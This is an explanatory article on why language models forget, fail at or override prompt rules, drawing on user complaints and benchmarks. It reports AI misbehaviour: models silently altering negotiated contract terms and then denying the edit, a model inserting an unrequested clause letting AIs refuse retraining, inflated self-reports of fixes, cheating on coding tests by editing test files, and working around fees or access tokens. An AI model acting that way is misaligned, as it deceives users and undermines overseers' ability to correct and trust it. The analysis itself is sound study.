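# Why language models forget repeated prompt rules and make basic reasoning errors in long, fully specified tasks

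## How a language model reads a prompt, and what users reported in the GPT-4 years

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which word or piece of a word is likely to come next, adding one, and repeating the calculation on the lengthened text. OpenAI released a chatbot built on such a model, ChatGPT, in November 2022. GPT-4, a stronger model released in March 2023, was good enough that people began to give it whole jobs, with long prompts (the text that tells a model what to do) explaining how to do them. Many then complained that the model broke rules they had stated several times, made mistakes in simple steps, or missed things that any person doing the job would notice. "Forgetting" became the usual word for all of these faults, but they are of several different kinds, and telling them apart requires a rough idea of how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

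### From prompt to reply

The example used throughout is an invented prompt from a caterer planning a standing reception for 120 guests in a hall without tables. Over two pages, she names five dishes and asks the model to choose a sixth, which must be warm. She gives every quantity: 120 beetroot tartlets, 120 chicken skewers, 90 slices of rye bread with smoked mackerel, 90 portions of the warm dish, 60 cheese straws and 60 lemon cakes. She wants a recipe for each dish and the total number of portions. She writes "No nuts" in the first line, in a note on allergies, and again at the end.

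Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within each layer, an operation called attention gives each earlier token a weight and combines information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. The weights sum to one, so giving more weight to one passage leaves less for the others. A large model runs many of these operations in parallel. When the model writes the ingredients of the tartlets, "no nuts" affects the result only if attention somewhere in the stack draws information from those tokens and later layers use it.

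Attention also runs in one direction, because a restriction called the causal mask lets a token draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it. The final "no nuts" therefore cannot change how the model encoded the list of dishes above it, although the recipes, which come afterwards, can draw on both. The same restriction applies to replies, so the model writes its first words without drawing on later ones. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gives a clear example. When asked whether 17077 is a prime number, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, wrote "No", worked through the steps, and concluded that 17077 is prime.

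The context is everything the model can draw on at a given moment: the prompt, the conversation so far and its own output. Its length is limited. *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish* (Pike, 2023) describes how a simple chat program drops the oldest text when it reaches the limit, which was then about 3,000 words. Eventually this removes the original instructions, so the model literally forgets them. GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023, could take in 128,000 tokens, many times the length of the caterer's two pages, so lost text is a less likely explanation for complaints about that model.

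No part of the model holds a list of rules and checks the reply against it. Features that seem to store rules mostly add text to the context. In July 2023, OpenAI introduced "custom instructions", a box where ChatGPT users could write standing requests. The feature pasted the user's profile into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation. According to wording shared by the programmer Simon Willison, the preamble above the profile described it as irrelevant to 99% of requests, which made it a poor place for a rule. From November 2023, subscribers could also build their own versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs. In *Exploring GPTs*, Willison (2023) wrote that these first seemed little more than a wrapper around GPT-4 with pre-written prompts, though he came to see more in the combination of features. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), a document on how its models should behave,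 gives each message a role such as "developer" or "user", which determines whose instruction takes priority when instructions conflict. The roles reach the model as markers in the same stream of tokens, and they affect its replies because of training.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) uses the two stages of training to distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Pre-training on a huge body of text takes months and gives the model its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result "just a fancy autocomplete". Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which companies repeat often, then trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions. It can bring out a capability or suppress it, so a model may be able to write a nut-free recipe and still not do so for a particular prompt. The tendency to keep to a rule is trained, and its strength can differ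 from one round of fine-tuning to the next.

GPT-4 and its contemporaries started on the answer straight away unless the prompt asked for the working first, usually with the phrase "think step by step". In the prime-number test, that phrase raised the March version of GPT-4 from 59.6% to 84.0% correct. Some of that gain may not have come from actually working through the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that the model often listed the divisors to try and then answered without trying them. The test was half primes and half random composites, so ruling out numbers by their last digit and calling the rest prime would also score about 84%.

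Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, to train models to write out such working without being asked. This text is called thinking, and the model reads it as more context. Once the thinking contains the line "tartlets: no nuts", a fresh copy of the rule is close to where the model will write the recipe.

### The complaints of 2023 and 2024

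The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen* collected complaints about ChatGPT in late November 2023. Danskiii, a Reddit user, had built about six custom GPTs with instructions that he or she called extremely articulate. Danskiii had marked rules as "very important" and told the model to review all the instructions after each output, but reported that they were "still regularly ignored". Danskiii was replying to another Redditor, who had argued that the new GPT-4 was exceptionally good at following instructions and that people were using it wrongly.

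On OpenAI's developer forum that month, a user reported in *Does anyone know why the custom instructions aren't working?* that ChatGPT could bring up information from the custom instructions if pressed, but kept ignoring them. If so, the text was still in the context. Another developer, in *ChatGPT is ignoring system messages*, had put notes containing the exact question and its answer into the system message, but this had no effect. Adding "Refer to your system message" to each query fixed the problem.

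The fullest account is a thread from early 2024, *GPT4-Turbo more "stupid/lazy"*. Its first poster found that GPT-4 Turbo did not keep using prescribed terminology through a whole response, and that the older GPT-4 had done better. Repeating an instruction helped somewhat, especially at the end of the prompt. When a prompt asked for both a web page with certain HTML attributes and text in a certain tone, the model tended to handle one of the two less well.

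A second poster, whose tasks had many steps, complained that the model skipped steps and overlooked an instruction to "stop and ask the User". The poster gave a sound explanation for this. The model has no internal step counter, only the sequence of tokens, so moving from step three to step four depends on attention connecting the end of one step with the instructions for the next. Naming the steps and building reminders into the output reduced the errors. The poster also suggested, as speculation, that GPT-4 Turbo used a form of attention that needs less compute. OpenAI has not published the design.

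That poster also objected to the word "lazy", which users by then applied to every kind of fault. In the poster's view, laziness meant refusing work, cutting answers short or leaving "put your code here" in place of code, and a model that did the work but lost a step was not being lazy. OpenAI's public response addressed laziness in this narrower sense. In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints about a lazier GPT-4 and said it had not updated the model since 11 November. In its notes on the next preview version, which a user quoted in the same thread, it promised fewer cases in which the model fails to complete a task. In February 2024 Fortune (2024) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had said ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy".

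In the December 2023 thread *How to make sure GPTs not forgetting part of the long instruction*, someone building a game as a custom GPT reported that it kept forgetting parts of a growing set of instructions. The builder later traced the problem to two rules. One forbade players to submit their score manually, and the other told the GPT to submit the score at the end of days 1, 2 and 3. The model had apparently applied the ban to its own submissions too, and rewording one rule solved the problem. An earlier reply had offered a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, blaming the number of rules on the grounds that the model would usually manage five but was likely to miss at least one of 25.

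### What an anecdote can establish

Such reports show that the failures happened and suggest causes worth testing, but they don't show how often models fail. Danskiii does not say how many replies followed the instructions, and "regularly" could mean one in twenty or one in two. Few people start a thread when a model follows a rule. For *An Empirical Study on Challenges for LLM Application Developers*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 29,057 posts from the OpenAI forum up to June 2024 and classified 2,364 by hand, including one about a system-prompt rule that worked "sometimes", but not always. Even a larger collection of posts would not give a failure rate, because it would only measure what developers ask about.

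The reports usually omit the prompts too. The first reply in the GPT-4 Turbo thread asked for specific prompts that had worked on the old model and failed on the new one. The poster added a lot of description but no full prompts with their outputs. The second poster admitted that their current prompts differed from the ones they had used six to nine months before. Perception may explain some of the remaining complaints. Willison thought in July 2023 that people were noticing more of the flaws because the novelty had worn off.

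The model version could also change, and users of the ChatGPT website generally could not see which one they were using. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found large differences. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, the March version complied in 99.5% of cases and the June version in 0.5%. These figures overstate the change, since the June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter. The drop on a second rule is harder to discount. When asked not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model", the March version complied on 74% of sensitive questions and the June version on 19%. Narayanan and Kapoor, criticising the paper's first release, argued that it showed changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability. They concede that the two can feel much the same to someone whose prompt has stopped working.

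A few users named the model versions they tested or measured the output. *Why are gpt-4-preview models giving me subpar performance?* reports running one combination of prompts on six models. Three preview versions ignored the persona in the system prompt, while three older ones kept it. In December 2023 Willison relayed a user's test of whether the date in the system prompt affected GPT-4 Turbo's answers. With 477 completions per condition, answers averaged 4,298 in length when the prompt gave the month as May and 4,086 when it gave December, about 5% less. This was one person's experiment, and it measured length rather than whether the model followed instructions, but it has the comparison that the other complaints lack.

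Complaints continued after GPT-4. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's help page for custom GPTs, *Troubleshooting GPTs*, still had an entry for GPTs that do not follow instructions. It advises builders to shorten the instructions and remove duplicate or conflicting rules, so writing "no nuts" three times goes against its advice. OpenAI is due to retire custom GPTs on 11 December 2026.

### Four faults in one catering plan

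Suppose a GPT-4-era model returns the caterer's plan. It is tidy and mostly right. The recipe for the beetroot tartlets ends with a handful of chopped walnuts. The plan copies all six quantities correctly but gives their total as 510 instead of 540. For the warm dish it proposes leek soup in bowls, which guests would have to eat standing up, with a glass in one hand and nowhere to put down the bowl or the glass. It also replaces the smoked mackerel with smoked salmon, remarking that salmon is more elegant for an evening reception.

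Real meal plans contained errors like the first two. Niszczota and Rybicka (2023), in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*, examined 56 diets that ChatGPT wrote for imaginary people with food allergies, apparently using a version older than GPT-4. A later review, *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition Research*, reports that four of the diets contained an allergen. Another review, *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, mentions almond milk in a nut-free diet. Wrong portions and calorie figures were more common than allergens.

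Newer systems are better at obeying a simple ban, but they can still fail to produce a usable plan. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from material in the prompt, includes a recipe assistant with an absolute rule against peanuts and dairy. Asked for oxtail macaroni and cheese, GPT-5.2 left out the dairy but did not give a complete dairy-free recipe. *ShanLiangRen* (2026), a meal-planning agent built around a language model, met every hard constraint in 300 test cases, while 78.9% of the nutrient targets checked were within the recommended range.

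The four faults may have little in common in their causes, although to the caterer they all look like the model ignoring what she told it. The walnuts may have appeared because the rule had too little influence by the time the model reached that recipe. The total is an arithmetic error, made with all the figures available. The model gave a reason for the salmon, so it evidently did process the request for mackerel. The caterer would naturally respond to all four faults by repeating the instruction in capitals, but she has no instruction to repeat for the soup, because she never wrote that guests must be able to eat with one hand.

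## Forgetting a rule, failing at it, and overriding it

The walnuts and the smoked salmon in the caterer's plan both break a rule, but probably in different ways. A rule here is a requirement stated in the prompt that the reply must meet. A model forgets a rule when the rule has no influence on the reply. It fails at a rule when the rule influences the reply but the model can't meet it. It overrides a rule when it has registered the rule but writes something else, because a later request or its own estimate of what the user needs influences the reply more.

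A model can forget a rule in this sense while the rule's text is still in its context. It overrides a rule when the rule enters the computation but something else determines the result, which doesn't require the model to have intentions like a person's.

As an example of failing, suppose the caterer also wants a menu card that describes each dish in exactly 200 characters. A GPT-4-era model would probably come close but miss, because it writes in tokens, which may be one character long or ten, and keeps no running count. A model that thinks first can draft a description, count its characters and revise it, and a model that can run code can count exactly. So whether a model can follow a rule depends partly on how it is set up.

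### Telling them apart

The obvious check for forgetting is to ask the model to recite the rule. If it can't, the software may have cut the text from the context. If it can, that doesn't show the model was using the rule during the task. The question "What did I say about nuts?" steers attention to the words "no nuts", but the text in the middle of a tartlet recipe may not. The forum user from November 2023 ran into this difference when ChatGPT could recall the custom instructions if pressed but kept ignoring them.

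A better check is to run the prompt several times with the rule and several times without it, since replies vary. If walnuts turn up equally often both ways, the rule had no effect. The caterer can't use this comparison for dishes that rarely contain nuts anyway, such as the cheese straws, because the model would comply with or without the rule.

Giving a model one rule alone tests whether it can follow that rule at all. A model that can't write 200 characters about a beetroot tartlet when asked for nothing else is unlikely to manage it in the middle of a catering plan. Success is harder to interpret, because a model may follow each rule separately and still miss one when it has to follow them all. Some rules also conflict, such as a request for a full recipe and a limit of twenty words. *Logical AI OS* (2026), which describes a program that checks a model's answers from outside, reports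 three cases in which a thinking model looped until it reached its text limit and delivered nothing. The requests were hard to satisfy, contradicted each other, or had confused the model.

A model's report that it has met a rule still needs to be checked. The same program told a small model which items in its answers were wrong and what the target values were, then asked it to change only those items and report on each one. The model reported fixing 25 items, but only 7 of them passed a second check. In 9 of its 27 answers, it also broke something that had been right. Forgetting seems an unlikely explanation here, because the program had just pointed out each error.

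Evidence of an override usually comes from what the model writes about its choice, such as the remark about the salmon. An explanation that the user asks for afterwards is weaker evidence. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents meant to make another model more willing to accept correction and retraining, "even in extreme cases". Without being asked or mentioning it, Opus 5.5 added a clause that let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The experiment failed. When Lundqvist pressed for a reason, Opus 5.5 acknowledged that he had not requested the clause, said that its notes recorded no reason for it, and offered a guess that began "Most likely".

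In *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, Breunig (2026) still thinks it is worth asking a model why it did something, because the answer can reveal a stray remark from hundreds of lines earlier. But he warns that a model will almost always apologise to a user who seems angry, even when it made a good choice.

Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is better evidence, though it too can differ from the answer. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to summarise documents that contained doubtful claims. One model reasoned at length that a document was fabricated propaganda, then wrote a summary that was unfaithful to the document. In that case, the reasoning at least showed the model's doubts. In other cases, GPT-4o was explicitly told to report only what the document stated, but wrote the opposite of the document's claim with no disclaimer. Readers might not notice the error,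 and those who did would take it for a misreading.

### Rules about length and rules about manner

People who run a working product seldom delete a rule just to see what happens, but one trial came close to doing so by accident. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027), a forthcoming conference paper, audits a GPT-4o agent that guided people through four sessions of reflection on their careers. The trial ran twice in 2025, and the team rewrote the system prompt between runs. The audit covers 17,930 turns from 185 participants. Two people first tested the coding scheme on a sample. The researchers then checked two newer language models against these human coders and used the models to label every turn.

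The second prompt limited replies to one or two sentences, and 72% of replies were that short, compared with 24% in the first round, when the prompt asked only for concise replies. The agent also carried out its scripted ending in 98% of sessions. It followed rules about manner much less consistently. The second prompt told it not to be overly agreeable or validate everything automatically, yet it praised or reassured people in 51.7% of its turns, or about a third if brief openers such as "Great" are excluded. It was also supposed to ask "gently challenging" questions, but it raised a doubt of its own in only 1.2% of turns. The rate was 1.1% under the first prompt, which didn't mention challenging people.

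Judging by these figures, the request for challenge had no visible effect, even though it was in the prompt the whole time. That fits the definition of forgetting, but the figures don't rule out that GPT-4o was simply bad at challenging people. Nepal and colleagues leave open whether any wording would have worked. The rule about praise probably had some influence, because praise fell from 84% of turns to 52% when the wording became firmer. But the participants also changed between the rounds, from students to a national sample, so the prompt may not explain the whole drop.

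Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules it could be graded on, though not all of them. The first prompt told the agent to ask one question at a time, which is easy to count, but 39% of its turns still required two or more answers. Even for the length limit, compliance fell within a session, from 82% early on to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

They suggest that countable rules do better because training and benchmarks reward what a program can score. That is plausible, but the rules also differ in whether they go against the model's habits. A rule to challenge someone goes against chat models' tendency to agree, which comes partly from training on human ratings, while a two-sentence limit does not. A rule to be warm would be just as hard to count, but an agent that praises people in half its turns would surely have kept it. To separate the two explanations, someone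 would have to test rules about manner that fit the model's habits as well as rules that go against them.

Results on newer models also count against a simple split. *MultiVerse* (2026) tests agents on tasks that people might delegate to them, with added instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent got the task itself right and broke only an instruction. Agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification, and what procedure to follow, such as avoiding redundant tool calls. A program can check much of the formatting and count the calls, so being easy to check evidently doesn't keep a rule from being broken. The failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the people who built the longer conversations kept adding instructions until a reference model failed.

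### Silent changes in business documents

An override does the most damage when the user doesn't find out about it. To measure how often that happens, AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave the same 145 requests to each of 15 models, for a total of 2,175 runs. The requests were lawful and clear, and came from 12 areas of business. They included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy, and updating the interface through which a company's programs communicate.

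By AlShikh's standard, the model should either write what the user requested or clearly separate any suggested changes from the main draft. It commits a silent override if it weakens or alters the instruction without flagging the change. For example, if two firms had agreed on payment within 90 days, the model would commit a silent override by writing 60 days without noting the change.

Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instructions in 62 of the 145 prompts, or 42.8%. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, did so in 43, or 29.7%. The other 13 models together had a rate of 5.8%. Among them, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate at 13.8%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 12.4%, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. These percentages count every scheduled prompt, including those without a complete result. Excluding the incomplete cases raises the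 rates for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 to 46.3% and 35.8%.

Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The pattern across business areas also makes forgetting an unlikely cause, since there is no obvious reason a model would forget a rule more often for contracts than for code. The two Claude models changed 70.8% of the legal drafts, against 19.9% for the others. In human resources, healthcare operations and finance, they changed roughly two thirds, while the others changed between 5% and 7%. The 145 prompts are spread across twelve areas, so each Claude figure probably rests on only about two dozen replies. Still, a draft in any of these fields can hurt a third party or lead to a court case, and a model trained to be careful about such things might well soften it.

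The exact rates depend on how strictly a person or model judges whether a softened clause changes the instruction or is only a choice of wording. A strict judge will find more overrides in a cautious writer's work. There may also be a commercial interest. A Waseem AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells its own language models to businesses. If he is the author, he competes with Anthropic for the customers these results would put off.

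AlShikh also confronted Claude about 65 of the overrides over four turns. Claude explicitly admitted substituting its own judgement in 75.4% of cases, and deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats in 20.0%. Because models apologise readily, the admissions add little to the evidence from the drafts.

Breunig's explanation, which has less to do with judgement, is that developers have trained models to act on everything the user mentions and to get on with the work, because users complain when a model checks in too often. While he was running experiments with Claude, an offhand remark or a question he meant to save for later would lead it to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He saw similar behaviour in GPT and GLM models. The silent edits largely stopped after he wrote out a method for Claude to follow, which included freezing the variables and changing one thing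 at a time. This is more consistent with Claude guessing too freely than with Claude resisting him. But an experimenter's half-formed remarks leave much more to guess than AlShikh's clear work orders, so the explanation may not apply to the legal drafts.

Claude models don't behave like this in every kind of work. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a test of coding assistants, a user wanted Claude Opus 5 to identify outdated subscription plans by looking for "2022" in their names. Before changing any code, the model replied that this check did not match the purpose the user had described and asked which plans should count. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions in 60 coding episodes each. The tests contained a deliberate conflict, and a model could cheat by writing a special case into the code or changing the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and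 disclosed the conflict in 96.7% of episodes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cheated in all 60. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore has the worst record on business drafts but one of the best on these coding tests, and neither result measures how faithful it is in general.

Agents can override restrictions as well as requests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction, such as a fee or a required access token, instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

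### A rule that forbids later exceptions

In all these cases it is fairly clear what the user wanted. *The lighthouse* (EshAlora, 2026), published on a personal website in October, describes a test where this is less clear. Nineteen models played through a 30-message story about a storm, a dog and a generator. The first message set one rule, that every reply must end with a separate line reading "[LOG SEALED]". The rule allowed no exceptions, even if the user later asked for one, and any such request would count as part of the story. Eight messages were traps, including a false authority on the radio and a fake system instruction. In message 28 the user stepped out of the story, declared the test over and asked the model to drop the rule.

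Thirteen models refused. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, LFM 2.5 and Hunyuan 4 gave in. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and MythoMax 13B, are small models that had never written the line correctly. Gemma wrote the words in every reply but never on a line of their own, which looks like failing at the rule, though only a run with the rule alone could confirm it. At message 28 it agreed to stop and then wrote them again.

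GPT-6 Astra clearly hadn't forgotten the rule. It left out the line at the five traps where the user asked for something, such as a one-word answer, and brought it back in the next reply every time until message 28. It also kept track of a detail it had invented, a note in the dog's collar, for eighteen turns.

Giving way at message 28 was wrong by the letter of the prompt. A rule that excludes later exceptions is useless if a later request can cancel it, and people do sometimes want to be held to such rules. Someone who is giving up smoking may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes and ignore any pleading. But people also change their minds, and a user who can't cancel their own formatting rule has a badly designed tool. Opus 5 wrote, along similar lines, that the earlier traps came from inside the story or posed as system-level overrides, whereas now the user was changing their own instruction,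 "so it's yours to change". The prompt had specifically ruled out such a change, but the model had no way to determine whether the user now meant it. Ranking instructions by role, as OpenAI's Model Spec does, wouldn't resolve the conflict, because both messages came from the user.

The consequences of breaking the rule seem a better guide. The line about the log protects nobody, so little is lost if a model drops it for a user who seems sincere, especially if the model says it is doing so, as Opus 5 did. If the caterer had written "no nuts, even if I ask for them later" and then asked for walnuts, the model should refuse, or at least ask whether the guest with the allergy is still coming. GPT-6 Astra's first lapse is harder to defend. In message 5 the user, still inside the story, asked for the colour of the flare, and the model answered only "Red", although the rule plainly applied to that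 reply.

Eleven models wrote the line in all 30 replies. The test included three Claude models and three GPT models, and in each family the most expensive model did worst. But each model ran only once, and the cost includes thinking, so the test can't show whether size, price or thinking was responsible.

The scores also don't distinguish between kinds of lapse. Opus 5 kept the line in 26 of 30 replies. Of the other four, one was cut off by a content filter and three followed from a single decision the model made at message 28. Claude Sonnet 5 kept the line in 29 replies. Its one lapse came at message 24, where there was no trap and the reply was otherwise complete, so of the two models, only Sonnet 5 seems to have forgotten the rule.

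## How many rules a model can keep at once

In the lighthouse test, a model had to follow one rule across 30 replies. The caterer sets dozens of rules for a single reply, counting each dish, quantity and ban as one. A model can look good or bad at following them depending on how it is scored. The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that a reply satisfies, and the all-rules rate is the share of replies that satisfy every rule. A model that follows 79 of 80 rules in every reply has a per-rule rate of nearly 99% and an all-rules rate of zero.

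### What the arithmetic predicts

If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and breaking one rule doesn't change its chance of breaking another, it follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per rule, it follows every rule in about 45% of replies when there are 80 rules (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45) and in about 0.7% when there are 500. To follow all 500 in 90% of replies, it could break each rule only about once in 4,700 replies.

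The forum user who said that a model usually manages five rules but misses at least one of 25 was describing this effect. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time, it follows all of five rules in 77% of replies and all of 25 in 28%. A constant error rate can therefore produce this pattern even if the model never becomes overloaded.

The formula relies on failures being independent. With ten rules each kept 90% of the time, it gives an all-rules rate of 35%. But if all the failures fall in the same tenth of the replies, the all-rules rate is 90%, and if every reply breaks exactly one rule, it is zero. The per-rule rate is 90% in all three cases, so the all-rules rate has to be measured directly.

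Which rate matters depends on how the reply will be used. A program that rejects any reply with an error needs a high all-rules rate, while someone who edits every draft by hand may be satisfied with a high per-rule rate. In both rates, walnuts in a tartlet and a missing heading each count as one broken rule, so the caterer would also want to know the rate for "no nuts" alone.

### Ten rules that fit together

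In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-era models on ManyIFEval, which adds one to ten rules to each of 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleeping well. The rules came from 15 types, including a set number of bullet points, a forbidden word and a ban on commas. The researchers combined only rules that a single text can satisfy, and a program checked whether the text followed each one.

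GPT-4o followed a single rule in 94% of replies on average, but the rate varied by type of rule. It always supplied a title when asked, but got the number of sentences right only 73% of the time. When given ten rules at once, it followed all ten in 21% of replies. That figure would have been 54% if it had still followed each rule 94% of the time, independently of the others. But adding rules lowered its success rate on each one to 85%, and 0.85¹⁰ is about 20%.

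| Model | Predicted from its rate with one rule | Predicted from its per-rule rate with ten | Measured all-rules rate with ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 48% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 43% | 38% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 82% | 78% |

Adding a rule therefore affects how often the model follows the others. Within a reply, though, breaking one rule does little to predict whether the model will break another. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison with a separate rate for each type of rule. Across six models, multiplying the rates for rules given alone missed the actual rate of following all ten rules by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the rates for rules given together missed it by 2 points.

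Thinking helped models meet all ten rules at once. DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, did so 38% of the time, compared with 19% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-thinking model. R1 went through the rules one at a time in its thinking. Raising o3-mini's thinking effort from low to high increased its rate from 53% to 78%.

The experiment doesn't show why adding rules lowers the success rate of each, but its companion test on Python code suggests one possible reason. When the only style rule was a limit of 79 characters per line, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to it in 97% of programs. With five more rules, it did so in 2%. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. Drops this steep suggest that one of the added rules clashed with the line limit. One of the five asked for the MIT licence notice, a standard legal text whose usual layout includes a line of 78 characters. Turning that line into a Python comment adds a hash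 sign and a space, which makes it 80 characters long. The researchers don't offer this explanation, and it may be wrong, but it illustrates how two rules can interfere with each other even when it's possible to follow both.

Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether replies followed the rules. With five rules, GPT-4o put the share of replies that followed every rule at 0.815, while the program found 0.574. With ten rules, the figures were 0.657 and 0.213. GPT-4o therefore overstated how often the models followed every rule and missed most of the decline from five rules to ten.

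This casts doubt on the size of the effect in earlier work. FollowBench, a 2023 test, added up to five constraints to a prompt one at a time and used GPT-4 to judge many of the replies. Quality fell for nearly all the models as constraints accumulated. But the part that mixed different kinds of constraint had only 17 prompts at each level, and models sometimes scored higher with more constraints.

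### Whether failures come in clusters

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 mostly newer models with one to 12 rules from 36 types. Many of the rules were harder than Harada's, such as avoiding a certain letter throughout, making each sentence longer than the last, and writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count. Software discarded combinations it found impossible to satisfy, including about 98% of the 12-rule candidates.

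The average rate at which models followed each rule fit a simple curve, starting at about 72% for one rule and falling to 92.2% of its previous value with each added rule. With eight rules, the models followed 41% of individual rules and all eight in 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it followed all of them in less than half of its replies.

Vasileva concludes that failures to follow different rules are nearly independent. For 601 pairs of rules, she calculated whether a reply that broke one was more likely to break the other. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means the two always fail together, the average was 0.067. The strongest links were between rules that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences tends to break both a rule about sentence count and a rule about the first letters of successive sentences.

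Her totals suggest somewhat more clustering than that. If failures were independent, a model that follows each rule 41% of the time would follow all eight less than 0.1% of the time. Part of the gap between this and the measured rate comes from averaging strong and weak models together. But applying the formula to each model separately and then averaging still gives only about 1.5%, roughly a quarter of what Vasileva measured. Small correlations between rules add up over many pairs, and some prompts are easier than others. Models also sometimes refuse, which breaks most of the rules at once. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed.

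The test's settings also lowered some scores. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. She explains the collapse by multiplying many numbers below 1, which produces a steep fall even if nothing sudden happens in the model. She also calls the collapse a phase transition, the physics term for a sudden change such as water freezing, but her explanation doesn't require one.

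Vasileva let three models answer each prompt five times and counted a success if any of the five replies met every rule. The models could then handle one or two more rules. This gain was only about two-fifths of what five independent attempts would give, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again.

Clustering is much stronger in real prompts. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected the system prompts of 50 working applications, including the coding assistant Cursor, and combined them with user requests. The resulting 707 prompts averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 rules. The models tested were released between 2024 and early 2025, and none followed more than 27.2% of the prompts completely. For prompts longer than 6,000 words, the share was close to zero for every model.

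GPT-4o followed 58.5% of the individual rules in these prompts. If its success on each rule were independent, it would follow every rule in a 12-rule prompt about 0.2% of the time, but it followed every rule in 26.4% of the prompts. The prompts vary in the number and difficulty of their rules, so a model can follow every rule in a short, easy prompt and break most of the rules in another. GPT-4o also judged the rules that a program couldn't check, and it may have been as lenient here as in ManyIFEval.

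Many of the rules applied only under a condition, like the caterer's instruction to mark a dish with a D if it contains dairy. GPT-4o met 35% of these, compared with 58% of the rules without conditions. Qi and colleagues removed the conditions from the rules that four models had broken and ran the prompts again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared. In those cases the model could carry out the rule but had misjudged whether it applied.

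### Five hundred keywords, then five thousand

The tests so far stop at about a dozen rules. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks a model to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words, such as "accountability". Each word counts as one rule, and a program searches the report for the exact word. The researchers tested 20 models and ran the test five times at each number of words, with a different selection of words each time.

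When asked to include 500 words, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68% of them, so its reports left out about 160. That figure counts each word as a separate rule, and the share of reports that followed all 500 rules must have been zero or close to it.

The models declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, both thinking models, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then fell. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout dropped quickly at the start, and models of this type levelled off at between 7% and 15%. At high counts, the errors were mostly omissions. At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout left out 35 words for every one it included in an altered form, such as "strategic" for "strategy".

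A model may leave out a word for reasons other than forgetting it. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so about every third word would have had to be a keyword. A longer report would have made the task easier. The test also discarded bare lists of words, refusals and incoherent reports and asked the model again, so the scores cover only the replies that were kept.

A year later, in May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported a rerun of IFScale. The company first repeated the test on three of the original models and got similar curves, within about 10 points even at 500 words. Newer models then scored 100% at 500 words. A per-rule rate of 100% means that every report contained every word, so the distinction between the two rates doesn't matter here.

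To find a limit, Arize expanded the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words at every level up to 5,000, except for a dip at 4,000. Beyond 5,000, it sometimes stopped and wrote that the request was impractical. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but at higher counts it sometimes used its whole output allowance on thinking and wrote little or no report. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving words out at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

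Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words when given 5,000. At first it often refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". Arize removed dangerous words from the vocabulary but still had to retry many requests.

Arize sells software for monitoring AI applications, and its post concludes that long instruction files are now "a verification problem", the kind of problem its product addresses. However, the scores come from a simple word search, and Arize published the code and data, so others can check them. The number of runs is a weaker part of the evidence, since the whole experiment made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5. Arize said it planned to turn the results into a formal paper that describes the method more fully.

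### Eighty rules and almost no perfect replies

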